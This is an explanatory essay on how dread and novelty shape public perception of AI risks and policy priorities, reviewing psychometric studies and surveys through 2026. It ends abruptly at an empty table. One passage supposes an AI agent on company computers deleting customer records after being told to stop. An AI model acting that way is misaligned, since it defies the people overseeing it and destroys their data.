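# How Dread and Novelty Shape Public Perception of AI Risks, and What That Does to Policy Priorities

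## What dread and novelty mean, and the argument about AI

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous something is, and it often differs from the statistics. For example, a traveller may feel afraid on a flight and relaxed on the drive home, though driving is far more likely to kill them per mile. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s, and sociologists and lawyers joined them later. Most of their cases are technologies, such as nuclear power, pesticides and genetic engineering. Researchers now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence (AI).

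Research on risk perception began with a disagreement over nuclear power. In the 1960s engineers and officials promoted it as clean and safe, and much of the public turned against it. Experts first thought that people had the facts wrong and would calm down once they had them right. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr instead studied the risks that society already tolerated. He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as drivers do, than when somebody else imposes them. Later researchers found a smaller gap, but the idea persisted that the public was reacting to more than the odds of dying.

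Psychologists then asked people directly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, argued that this was of practical use because people respond to the hazards they perceive, and if they perceive them wrongly, efforts at protection will probably go to the wrong places. A year earlier, in *Rating the Risks*, they had compared people's risk ratings for 25 activities and technologies with technical estimates of how many people each one kills in a year. Experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean only annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

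Either lay people had the numbers wrong, or they were answering a different question. Looking back in 2016 on the work since 1978, Slovic said that the early research had been too harsh on the public. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap between lay judgments and the numbers is error.

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a staircase. Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, which can differ from the deaths or losses to expect from it. A nervous flyer, for example, judges flying to be very risky even though the expected deaths are low. When researchers have people rate many hazards on many scales (the "psychometric paradigm"), the ratings fall into a few bundles, of which dread and novelty are the most important.

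Dread risk combines feelings of dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and unfair or involuntary exposure. A plane crash has nearly all of these traits, since the passenger cannot steer and many people die at once. A fall down the stairs has almost none, although falls kill a great many people. Unknown risk, or novelty, describes hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed in their effects, and poorly understood both by those exposed and by science. *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports checklist that Slovic reviewed, notes that people in some areas fear West Nile virus because it is new, because they hear a lot about it, and because some uncertainty remains. Fine particles in the air, a chronic danger, cause little fear compared with the danger scientists see in them. A hazard can rank high on one factor and low on the other. Most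 people dread a plane crash but understand it well, while a new sweetener may be a mystery to them without causing dread.

### How a feeling becomes a judgment

Ratings show that dread and perceived risk go together, but not why. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which are easy to confuse because they often act at the same time.

Availability is the most familiar of these biases. People who don't know how common something is tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) gives the example of earthquake insurance. The share of people who have it jumps after an earthquake, then declines steadily as vivid memories fade. Slovic and colleagues found the same bias when people judged the frequency of 41 causes of death. Imagined events can have the same effect as remembered ones. In the debate over recombinant DNA (splicing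 genes from one organism into another), the scarier scenarios got more publicity, and scenarios people have heard many times are easy to picture. Imagined examples matter most for AI, because the AI catastrophes that almost everyone has seen are fictional ones in films.

The affect heuristic is judging something by affect, the quick sense that it is good or bad. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people's mental images of a hazard are tagged with these feelings, and that people consult the tags instead of weighing pros and cons. Risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world, because societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless. But people tend to think that the more beneficial something is, the safer it is. They see vaccines, for example, as both very beneficial and safe. This is what one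 would expect if both judgments come from one overall feeling.

Ratings of risk and benefit would also move in opposite directions if people were calculating a net balance and using it for both answers. To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues had 54 first-year psychology students rate 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. Half the students had about five seconds per rating, too little for much calculation. The inverse relationship between risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, and the average correlation across students was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. The result is in the predicted direction, but the sample was small, and the difference only approached statistical significance when the comparison used each student's own set of ratings.

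A second experiment is better evidence because it manipulated people's feelings. Information that raised a technology's apparent risk led people to judge its benefits lower, and information that raised its apparent benefits led them to judge its risks lower. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues put the original correlation at −0.74, with an interval from −0.92 to −0.30. There is little doubt that the correlation is negative, but its size is quite uncertain.

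Probability neglect is easily confused with availability, which leads people to estimate the odds badly. In probability neglect, as Sunstein describes it, people caught up in a strong emotion focus on how bad the outcome would be and hardly consider the odds at all. His main evidence is an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. When the outcome was losing $20, the median answer was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, roughly in line with the expected losses. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10.

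Sunstein's own experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment by 173 per cent when the cancer was described plainly and by 81 per cent when it was described gruesomely, but the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. People are also poor at telling small probabilities apart when no strong emotion is present. In one study they offered about the same insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000 and one in ten million. So insensitivity to the size of a tiny risk is not by itself a sign of fear. Sunstein adds that attending to the worst case may be a sensible policy where nobody can assign a probability, a qualification that bears directly on AI.

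All of this suggests that people overreact to catastrophes, but psychic numbing makes them underreact. Slovic (2023), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay first published in 2007, asked why decent people so often ignore genocide. He starts from the fact that sensation grows more slowly than its cause, so a light four times as intense may look only twice as bright. Concern for human life seems to behave in a similar way. The first death matters enormously and each further one adds less, so someone who considers saving 87 lives and then, separately, saving 88 will feel hardly any difference. In a study that Slovic reports, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. By implication, people valued saving 9,000 lives in the smaller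 group as much as saving 100,000 in the larger one.

The fall-off can be steeper than that. In another study Slovic describes, people could donate up to $5 of their earnings to a hunger charity. They gave far more after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, than after reading that millions were hungry, and mentioning the millions alongside Rokia's story reduced donations. The effect depends on people considering one case at a time. When Israeli researchers asked people to choose between helping one sick child and helping seven others, 69 per cent chose the seven.

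Psychic numbing therefore predicts that people respond too little to a mass threat, whereas the usual complaint about dread is that they respond too much. Both can be true, because feelings depend on images, and a large number doesn't bring one to mind. Human extinction is the largest possible loss, but the phrase alone may leave people fairly unmoved, while a film in which a machine hunts one family through a house would move them. Anyone who blames dread for the public's view of AI has to say which of these people are thinking of when they answer a question about it.

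An accident's signal value is what it seems to reveal about the chance of similar or worse accidents to come. When a coach skids off an icy road and kills people, everyone else learns very little about future risk. A small failure in a system that few people understand may kill no one but still suggest that the operators are not in control. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged that the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, and may have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

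Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink the response to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the idea from communications engineering. A signal about a danger passes through "stations" such as the scientist who assesses it, the agency that manages it, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station filters the message, adds meaning to it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful single way to change the message's strength. The response then has effects such as lost sales, protests or new rules, which send out further signals. The process can also shrink the response, as when the public showed relatively little interest in radon gas in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt, although all three were serious and well documented.

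The scheme describes more than it predicts. Its inventors called it a fledgling framework and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards will provoke an outcry. They also denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, so "amplification" is not meant as a criticism.

### The argument about AI

People who apply this research to AI usually divide AI's dangers into existential risk and immediate harms. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, fraud, job loss and unreliable output.

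Some harms fit neither class cleanly. A person who used AI to help design a pathogen might soon kill millions of people without ending humanity or involving a machine that escapes control. An AI system doing tasks on a company's computers might delete the customer records after being told to stop. That damage would be ordinary and immediate, but the failure would be a small version of the one that people who worry about extinction have in mind. Whether the two classes compete for attention depends partly on which class people put such cases in.

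The argument makes four claims. First, people dread AI and see it as new. Second, vivid scenarios of humanlike machines turning on people increase that dread. Third, these scenarios displace concern about less dramatic failures. Fourth, policy priorities follow that shift in concern. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others were true.

In theory, AI fits the first link of the argument well. It brings to mind loss of control and catastrophe, and most people never agreed to be exposed to it. But AI becomes less novel as people use it, and their feelings about it can be positive. The affect heuristic implies that someone who is fond of a chatbot will judge AI safer than the evidence warrants.

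The second link depends on availability and on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as intentions, feelings or a mind to a machine. A vengeful robot is easier to picture than a credit-scoring program that is slightly wrong about a great many people. This link still lacks evidence that the fear audiences feel at the cinema carries over to real AI.

Much of the public dispute is over the third link, the distraction hypothesis, which is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its immediate harms. The psychology supports this hypothesis less than its defenders tend to assume. The mechanisms above explain how one fear grows or fails to grow, and none of them requires another fear to shrink. The affect heuristic suggests the opposite. If a frightening story gives people a bad feeling about AI as a whole, they should rate its less frightening risks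 higher too, much as Three Mile Island may have made people warier of chemical plants. The distraction hypothesis needs the further assumption that people, newspapers or legislatures have a fixed amount of attention, which is more plausible for a legislature's calendar than for a person's worries.

The fourth link has at least one precedent. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency handled ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, in 1984. The public was intensely worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists, politicians and the public therefore heard about contaminated food and water but not about the air. Critics fear something similar for AI, though this case involved only one agency and one chemical.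 Sunstein expects the pattern to be common because officials face demands to act on the most frightening outcome, even when it is improbable. But governments also hear from companies, experts and other governments, any of which might set the agenda regardless of what the public dreads. Even if a government did follow public dread, its priorities would be wrong only if the dramatic danger deserved less attention than it got, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to judge that.

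## How researchers measure dread and novelty, and where AI falls

The argument about AI starts with the claim that people dread it and see it as new. Psychologists measure dread and novelty with the psychometric method, which turns thousands of ratings into a map with one point for each hazard. If AI is on the map, its position shows whether people rate it more like nuclear power or more like bicycles.

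### From ratings to a map

Researchers start with a list of hazards, which might include handguns, vaccinations and skiing. They ask people to rate each hazard on several scales, usually from 1 to 7. One scale might run from risks that people can think about calmly to risks that they dread, and another from risks that kill one person at a time to risks that kill many at once. The researchers then average the ratings across people to get one score for each hazard on each scale.

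The table below gives invented ratings for four hazards on four scales. A 7 means the most dread, the most deaths at once, the greatest chance that an accident is fatal, or the newest risk.

| Hazard (invented ratings) | Dread | Many deaths at once | Fatal accidents | Newness | Average of dread, many deaths and fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Dams | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
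| A new sweetener | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Lawnmowers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Next, the researchers look for scales that rise and fall together. They use the correlation, which is 1 when two scales move together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. In the table, the correlations among dread, many deaths and fatal accidents lie between 0.83 and 0.96. The correlations of newness with those three scales lie between −0.26 and 0.32. A hazard's dread rating therefore predicts its ratings for many deaths and fatal accidents fairly well, but barely predicts its newness rating. Because dread, many deaths and fatal accidents give nearly the same information, their average can stand in for all three.

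With nine or eighteen scales, nobody can do this by eye, so researchers use principal component analysis. It finds the weighted average of all the scales that preserves as much as possible of the difference between hazards, then a second weighted average that does the same for what is left. On the invented ratings, the first component gives about equal weight to dread, many deaths and fatal accidents, and almost none to newness. It accounts for 71 per cent of the variation. The second component, which is mostly newness, accounts for the other 29 per cent. Real ratings never divide so neatly. Researchers then plot the hazards, with dread increasing from left to right and newness from bottom to top. Nuclear power is at the far right, the sweetener at the top, dams at the bottom and lawnmowers at the far left.

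The procedure produces only weights, and a researcher decides from them to call a component "dread". It also cannot detect a trait that nobody asked about. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed some of the original ratings in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* and pointed out that the early studies had no scales for trust, outrage or blame.

### Nuclear power at the edge of the map

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues set the pattern for this research in 1978, when they surveyed 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to handguns. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording, so its questionnaire shows what the original respondents were asked. Some people judged each item's benefits to society. Others judged the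 risk of dying from it, giving 10 to the least risky item, 20 to anything twice as risky, and so on. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much a person can control it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

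The dread question asks whether "people" have a gut-level dread of the risk, not whether the respondent does. Some answers may therefore be guesses about public opinion, so a dread score may not show how afraid the respondents themselves are.

In 1978 the nine scales reduced to two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, though involuntary exposure was then part of unknown risk. In *Rating the Risks*, nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale, whereas people saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. The League members and a group of students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. Members of the local Active Club ranked it eighth, and experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. The experts rated hazards on the nine scales much as the lay groups did, but their ratings were unrelated to how risky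 they thought a hazard was.

Lay people's expectations of disaster explain a good part of this. The researchers asked how many deaths each technology would cause in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Based on their answers, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the technical assessment of the time, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and the odds against it in any one year at about two million to one. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because "prompt" deaths exclude later cancers.

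Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) gave the map its best-known form, adding traits such as unfairness to the dread factor and unobservable effects to the unknown risk factor. Researchers have repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, according to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* This factor gets much less attention than the other two, though it could matter for a technology that reaches almost everyone.

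Fox-Glassman and Weber surveyed 83 Americans online in August 2013, 35 years after the original study. Respondents ranked the risks in nearly the same order. Handguns had the highest average risk score, 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, although respondents also thought nuclear power more beneficial than most of the other items. The ratings still reduced to two factors, dread and uncertainty, but dread had more influence than in 1978. Involuntary exposure, previously associated with unknown risk, now contributed more to dread.

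### Why novelty is the weaker half

Newness has a place on the classic map, but it may not add much to dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn tested this using data that Slovic's group collected in 1978 and 1979 from 175 people, who rated 90 hazards on 18 scales. They dropped six items, such as warfare, and used regression, which estimates how much each trait matters when the others are held constant. On its own, newness was associated with more dread, with a coefficient of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship. When the regression included traits such as the threat to future generations, the coefficient fell to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. So the extra dread of newer hazards came mainly from their other frightening traits.

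The same analysis separates dread from perceived risk, which writers often conflate. The number of deaths people expected from a hazard strongly predicted how risky they called it, but had little effect on how much they dreaded it. Both ratings fell when people saw personal or economic benefits, even though the questions covered only harm. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that a risk rating is closer to a judgment of harm minus benefit than of harm alone.

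A much larger collection of ratings casts more doubt on novelty. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, started from 10,351 nouns and verbs and kept 1,004 that could plausibly name a risk, including "vaccination", "nuclear energy" and "artificial intelligence". They called the result the Basel Risk Norms. One sample of 1,506 people each judged the riskiness of 100 items, and a separate sample of 2,360 people each rated 20 items on nine scales much like those of 1978. Each item therefore received about 150 judgments of riskiness and about 47 ratings on each scale. Because different people answered the two sets of questions, no one's judgment of a hazard's riskiness could influence their ratings of its traits.

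The nine scales explained 81.8 per cent of the variation in perceived risk among the 1,004 items (95 per cent interval 79.2 to 84.3). The researchers checked this on items they had held back while fitting the model, so the figure is not a product of overfitting. The questions that Fischhoff and his colleagues chose in the 1970s still capture most of what makes one thing seem riskier than another. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words people associate with each risk, the explained share rose to 91.0 per cent, partly because those associations carry extra information about feeling and familiarity.

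The two-factor map did less well than the scales. The first component captured dread and fatality and correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second component did not capture "unknown" as expected. Whether a risk was known and whether it was new were tied at least as closely to the first component as to the second. The second component also explained barely more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth.

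The methods used may explain part of the difference. The early researchers rotated their components so that each scale belonged as clearly as possible to one component. Hussain and colleagues describe only a principal component analysis, and without rotation the first component tends to capture what most scales have in common. The choice of items also matters, since 30 that researchers picked by hand may not vary in the same ways as 1,004 drawn from a vocabulary.

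Other studies give mixed support for the two factors. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) had 382 people rate 24 activities and technologies, nine of them tied to newer worries such as global warming and fake news, and the average ratings again reduced to dread and unknown risk. *Public health crisis as a stress test* covers Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Across all four topics, catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. Newness did not group consistently, and for two of the topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

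Dread has held up well as a summary of how people rate hazards, while the results for novelty depend on which hazards researchers include and which scale they use to measure it. Showing that people consider AI new is not enough to show that they fear it for that reason.

### Where AI falls

Hussain and colleagues include AI among their 1,004 risks. Their paper does not report the ratings for AI, but they are in the public dataset. Data collection ended on 10 October 2022, just before the public launch of ChatGPT, so the ratings would not reflect any change in perception since then.

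The classic scales also suit AI badly. The Basel questionnaire asks whether death from a risk is immediate or delayed, and whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers. To answer for AI, a respondent has to imagine AI killing somebody. Harms such as a program unfairly rejecting job applicants or a chatbot getting facts wrong don't fit these scales well. So a high dread score for AI could partly come from the questions, which lead people to think of lethal scenarios rather than most immediate harms.

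More recently, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) had people rate digital hazards for dread and unknown risk in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted respondents into four profiles, and AI was the least familiar and most uncertain hazard in all of them. This is the most direct evidence that AI ranks high on novelty. But the study compared AI only with other digital hazards, so it doesn't show whether AI seems stranger than, say, nuclear power. The finding also concerns unfamiliarity, not dread.

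A different approach is to ask what AI might do. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, with a sample matched to the population on traits such as age and education. They wrote 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time and showed each person 15 of them. For each statement people rated how likely it was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral. These are some of the average ratings:

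| Statement about AI in ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse it | 67.7 | 68.4 | −27.0 | −66.1 |
| It supervises our private life | 55.6 | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 |
| It determines warfare | 23.8 | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |
| It decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 24.5 | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
| Humans can no longer control it | 18.1 | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
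| It destroys humanity | −19.8 | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| It prefers certain groups of people | 13.0 | 38.2 | −21.2 | −32.5 |
| It carries out medical diagnoses | 47.0 | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 12.7 | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |

The statements with the highest risk ratings are about crime, surveillance and war, which already exist and which AI would make worse. "AI considers humans as a threat", the idea behind many films, scored 39.3, only a little above average. Less dramatic harms did not consistently rank high either. AI in hiring and firing scored 58.0, AI that decides on loans 42.1, and AI that favours certain groups 38.2.

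Surprisingly, respondents ranked AI destroying humanity only 28th in risk among the 71 statements, below AI writing the news independently, which scored 50.3. Likelihood and risk were not significantly correlated across the statements, so respondents did not generally discount unlikely events, though they may have done so for extinction. Psychic numbing might also explain the low ranking, since the statement brings no particular victim to mind.

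A simpler explanation is haste. The median respondent finished the questionnaire in under ten minutes. Respondents' average value for AI destroying humanity was −43.4, almost the same as for AI making people lonely, at −43.5. Few people would rate those outcomes as about equally bad on reflection. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method records quick rather than careful judgments. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how much worse people would think one outcome than another, though they are good evidence of what people react to.

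The ratings also fit the affect heuristic. Statements rated as riskier were rated as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52. Risk and benefit together accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in value, with benefit counting for more than risk. Some of that fit probably comes from the design, since the same people gave all the ratings one after another and could keep them consistent. In the Basel Risk Norms, different people supplied the two sides of the comparison.

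The survey had no scale for dread or novelty, so it shows which uses of AI seem risky but not why. One question does offer a hint about control, a component of dread. Asked to choose a single top priority in governing AI, 45.3 per cent of respondents chose human control and supervision, 13.0 per cent transparency, and 4.8 per cent diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

It also shows how little an average rating of "AI" can mean. The risk ratings ran from −22.5 for a humorous AI to 68.4 for criminal misuse. The overall average of 34.7 depends on how many grim statements the researchers put on the list, and they acknowledge that they included many. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise found that support varies widely with the task that AI performs. Anyone who answers a question about AI in general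 has to choose a kind of AI to think about, and two people who give the same answer may be thinking of a chess program and an armed drone. This also complicates comparisons between groups, such as the one between the public and academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024).

### Countries, and kinds of people

Most of the ratings above come from Western countries. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. The average risk rating was 18.4 among the Germans and 3.5 among the Chinese. The average benefit rating was 7.1 among the Germans and 21.5 among the Chinese. Overall, the Chinese respondents felt positive about the scenarios and the Germans felt negative. The Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk in their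 overall view, while the Chinese weighted the two about equally.

The researchers recruited these volunteers through their own social networks, and most were young and highly educated. The effect is visible within Germany, where the larger survey's average risk rating of 34.7 differs from the small sample's by 16 points, more than the 15 points between the German and Chinese volunteers. The median age was 25 in the small German sample and 51 in the large one, and older people in the larger survey rated AI as riskier. The direction of the national difference is plausible, because GovAI also reports that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Western countries, but its size is unknown. Results for single statements are even less reliable, because each person saw only 15 of them. Every German who rated "AI knows my secrets" gave it the lowest possible value,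 but only about a dozen people per country rated each statement.

Averages also hide differences within a country. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found clear dread and unknown factors in their averages, but only modest support for them in individual answers. The map describes how hazards differ for a population, and individuals may not all see hazards that way.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) classified people rather than hazards. They used the answers of 5,255 American adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. Three more covered excitement, trust and regulation. The researchers applied latent class analysis, which groups people who tend to give the same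 pattern of answers.

The researchers sorted respondents into four groups. The largest, the "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8 per cent), were mostly "very concerned" about everything on the list. The "Extreme Alarm" group (29.1 per cent) were "extremely concerned" about nearly all of it, and the "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5 per cent) were "somewhat concerned". The "AI Ambivalent" (10.6 per cent) gave scattered answers and were the most excited about AI and the most willing to trust it. Men were about twice as likely as women to be in the last group, but demographic and political traits together explained very little about which group people belonged to.

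The data only partly support Rafe and colleagues' description of the groups as different in kind and not just in degree. Three of the four groups differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely", and the model's fit improved with each group the researchers added, up to the seven they tried. They chose four partly because the smallest of five groups would have held only 1.5 per cent of the sample.

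People in the Extreme Alarm group also rated speeding, drink-driving and other road dangers in their community as more serious than the other groups did. Rafe and colleagues take this as a sign that a person's general outlook shapes their fear of many hazards. If so, part of what looks like a reaction to AI's particular traits is a reaction to hazards in general. However, the differences between groups were small, and respondents who habitually chose the strongest answer would produce much the same pattern. It was also the Moderate Skeptics, not the Extreme Alarm group, who judged AI drivers most harshly.

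The 29 per cent in the "Extreme Alarm" group were alarmed about immediate harms involving fraud, privacy, bias and jobs. None of the nine questions mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the survey cannot show whether this group also worries about existential risk.

Ratings of AI also go out of date faster than ratings of bicycles. Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost the same ranking after 35 years partly because most items on the list had changed slowly, while AI has changed quickly. ChatGPT appeared between the Basel ratings of 2022 and the American survey of 2024, and Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis showing that newspaper headlines about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. People who talk to an AI system every day may stop finding it new while still dreading what it could become, or they may lose the dread as well. To find out, researchers would have to ask comparable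 samples to rate the same statements every year.

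## What polls show people fear about AI, and how much it matters to them

Opinion polls come closest to a yearly record of how comparable people answer the same questions. Pollsters question a thousand or more people at a time, choose them to resemble the whole population, and sometimes repeat a question for years. But they rarely use separate scales for dread and novelty, and often ask only whether people are worried.

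American polls that touch on AI catastrophe give figures from 6 to 73 per cent, and much of that range depends on whether the pollster measured worry, judged likelihood or salience. Worry is the concern people report when a pollster raises a danger. Judged likelihood is how probable they think the danger is. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things they care or vote about. A homeowner may tell a pollster that they worry about house fires, but think a fire in their own house unlikely and think more often about the mortgage.

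### What worries people when a pollster asks

Worry about extinction is widespread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national American poll published on 30 September, found 38 per cent "very concerned" and 35 per cent "somewhat concerned" that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which of two dangers worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents (programs that act on their own). In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

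When asked to choose between two dangers, more people chose a human with a dangerous tool than a machine that acts alone, which is the usual film villain. This is some evidence against the idea that films set the public's fears. But the choice doesn't measure how much people fear the danger they didn't pick, since someone terrified of both still has to choose one.

More people worry about nearer harms than about extinction, at least when one survey covers both. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 American adults in February and March, found that 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The figure was 84 per cent for misinformation, 83 per cent for personal privacy, 79 per cent for children's development and 76 per cent for government surveillance. The questions were about technology in general, so some people may have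 had social media or nuclear weapons in mind.

Polls specifically about AI show a similar concern with privacy and work. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported an April Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters thought AI hurts privacy and 13 per cent thought it helps. On American job creation, 56 per cent thought it hurts and 21 per cent thought it helps. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 71 per cent of the 3,488 adults in a June Pew Research Center survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs.

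*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 Americans read about 16 possible problems with AI in October 2025 and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian governments using AI for control, job loss, concentration of power, autonomous weapons and the gradual handing of control to AI systems. The top three scored clearly above almost all the rest, but the order in the middle is uncertain because those scores were close. Clearer Thinking recruited the participants through its own platform, so the sample may not represent the country.

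The study also challenges the usual division between dramatic catastrophes and dull everyday failures, because fears about immediate harms can be vivid too. Its description of scams involved criminals who clone a child's voice and call the parents for money, which is as easy to picture as a killer robot and has an identifiable victim.

Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about what they fear. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as in earlier years, followed by another world war and AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy was seventh. AI harming the environment came just below high medical bills, which ranked eighteenth, and AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25. The AI fears near the top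 of the list are about institutions. People who already distrust their government may see AI as a new tool that the wrong people will use, which would also fit the answers to Quinnipiac's question about people and agents.

When a poll lists risks, people can react only to the ones on the list. In Britain, YouGov instead had an AI program interview people about AI. Harmful uses such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content came up in 32 per cent of the interviews, and ethics, fairness and social impact in 26 per cent. An AI program also drafted the topic descriptions, so the division between the two groups is not clear-cut. Still, the result resembles the German ratings, in which people rated criminal misuse as riskier than AI destroying humanity. Britain, Germany and the United States are all rich Western countries, so the pattern may not hold in China or India.

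Films may still shape how people picture the dangers of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a report on an Associated Press poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main worry was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway around the clock. He also brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator*, adding, "People relate to that." He seems to have expected others to share the reference, while his own fear was about work. One interview proves little, but Theusch could have answered "very concerned" to almost any question about AI, and the pollster wouldn't have known whether he had lost jobs or killer robots in mind.

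### How likely people think catastrophe is, and how much it matters to them

In September 2026 Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults that asked about risk rather than worry. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In total, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk.

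These answers are hard to read as estimates of probability. Someone might call a 1 per cent chance of extinction "moderate" because so much is at stake. If one adult in six really thought the end of humanity almost certain, we would expect it to show more in how people save, vote and plan. Some respondents probably chose the strongest answer to express alarm, as the affect heuristic would predict.

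The magazine The Argument asked a blunter question and got a much lower figure. In its survey of 3,008 registered voters, carried out between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did rank AI there. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else, a gap small enough to come from rounding. In that survey, believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity was almost unrelated to ranking AI as a top issue.

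The following table puts these figures beside answers from an August 2025 poll, with the questions shortened. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three causes they thought most likely to lead to human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common choice, at 55 per cent, followed by climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

| Question | Poll | Share (per cent) |
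|---|---|---|
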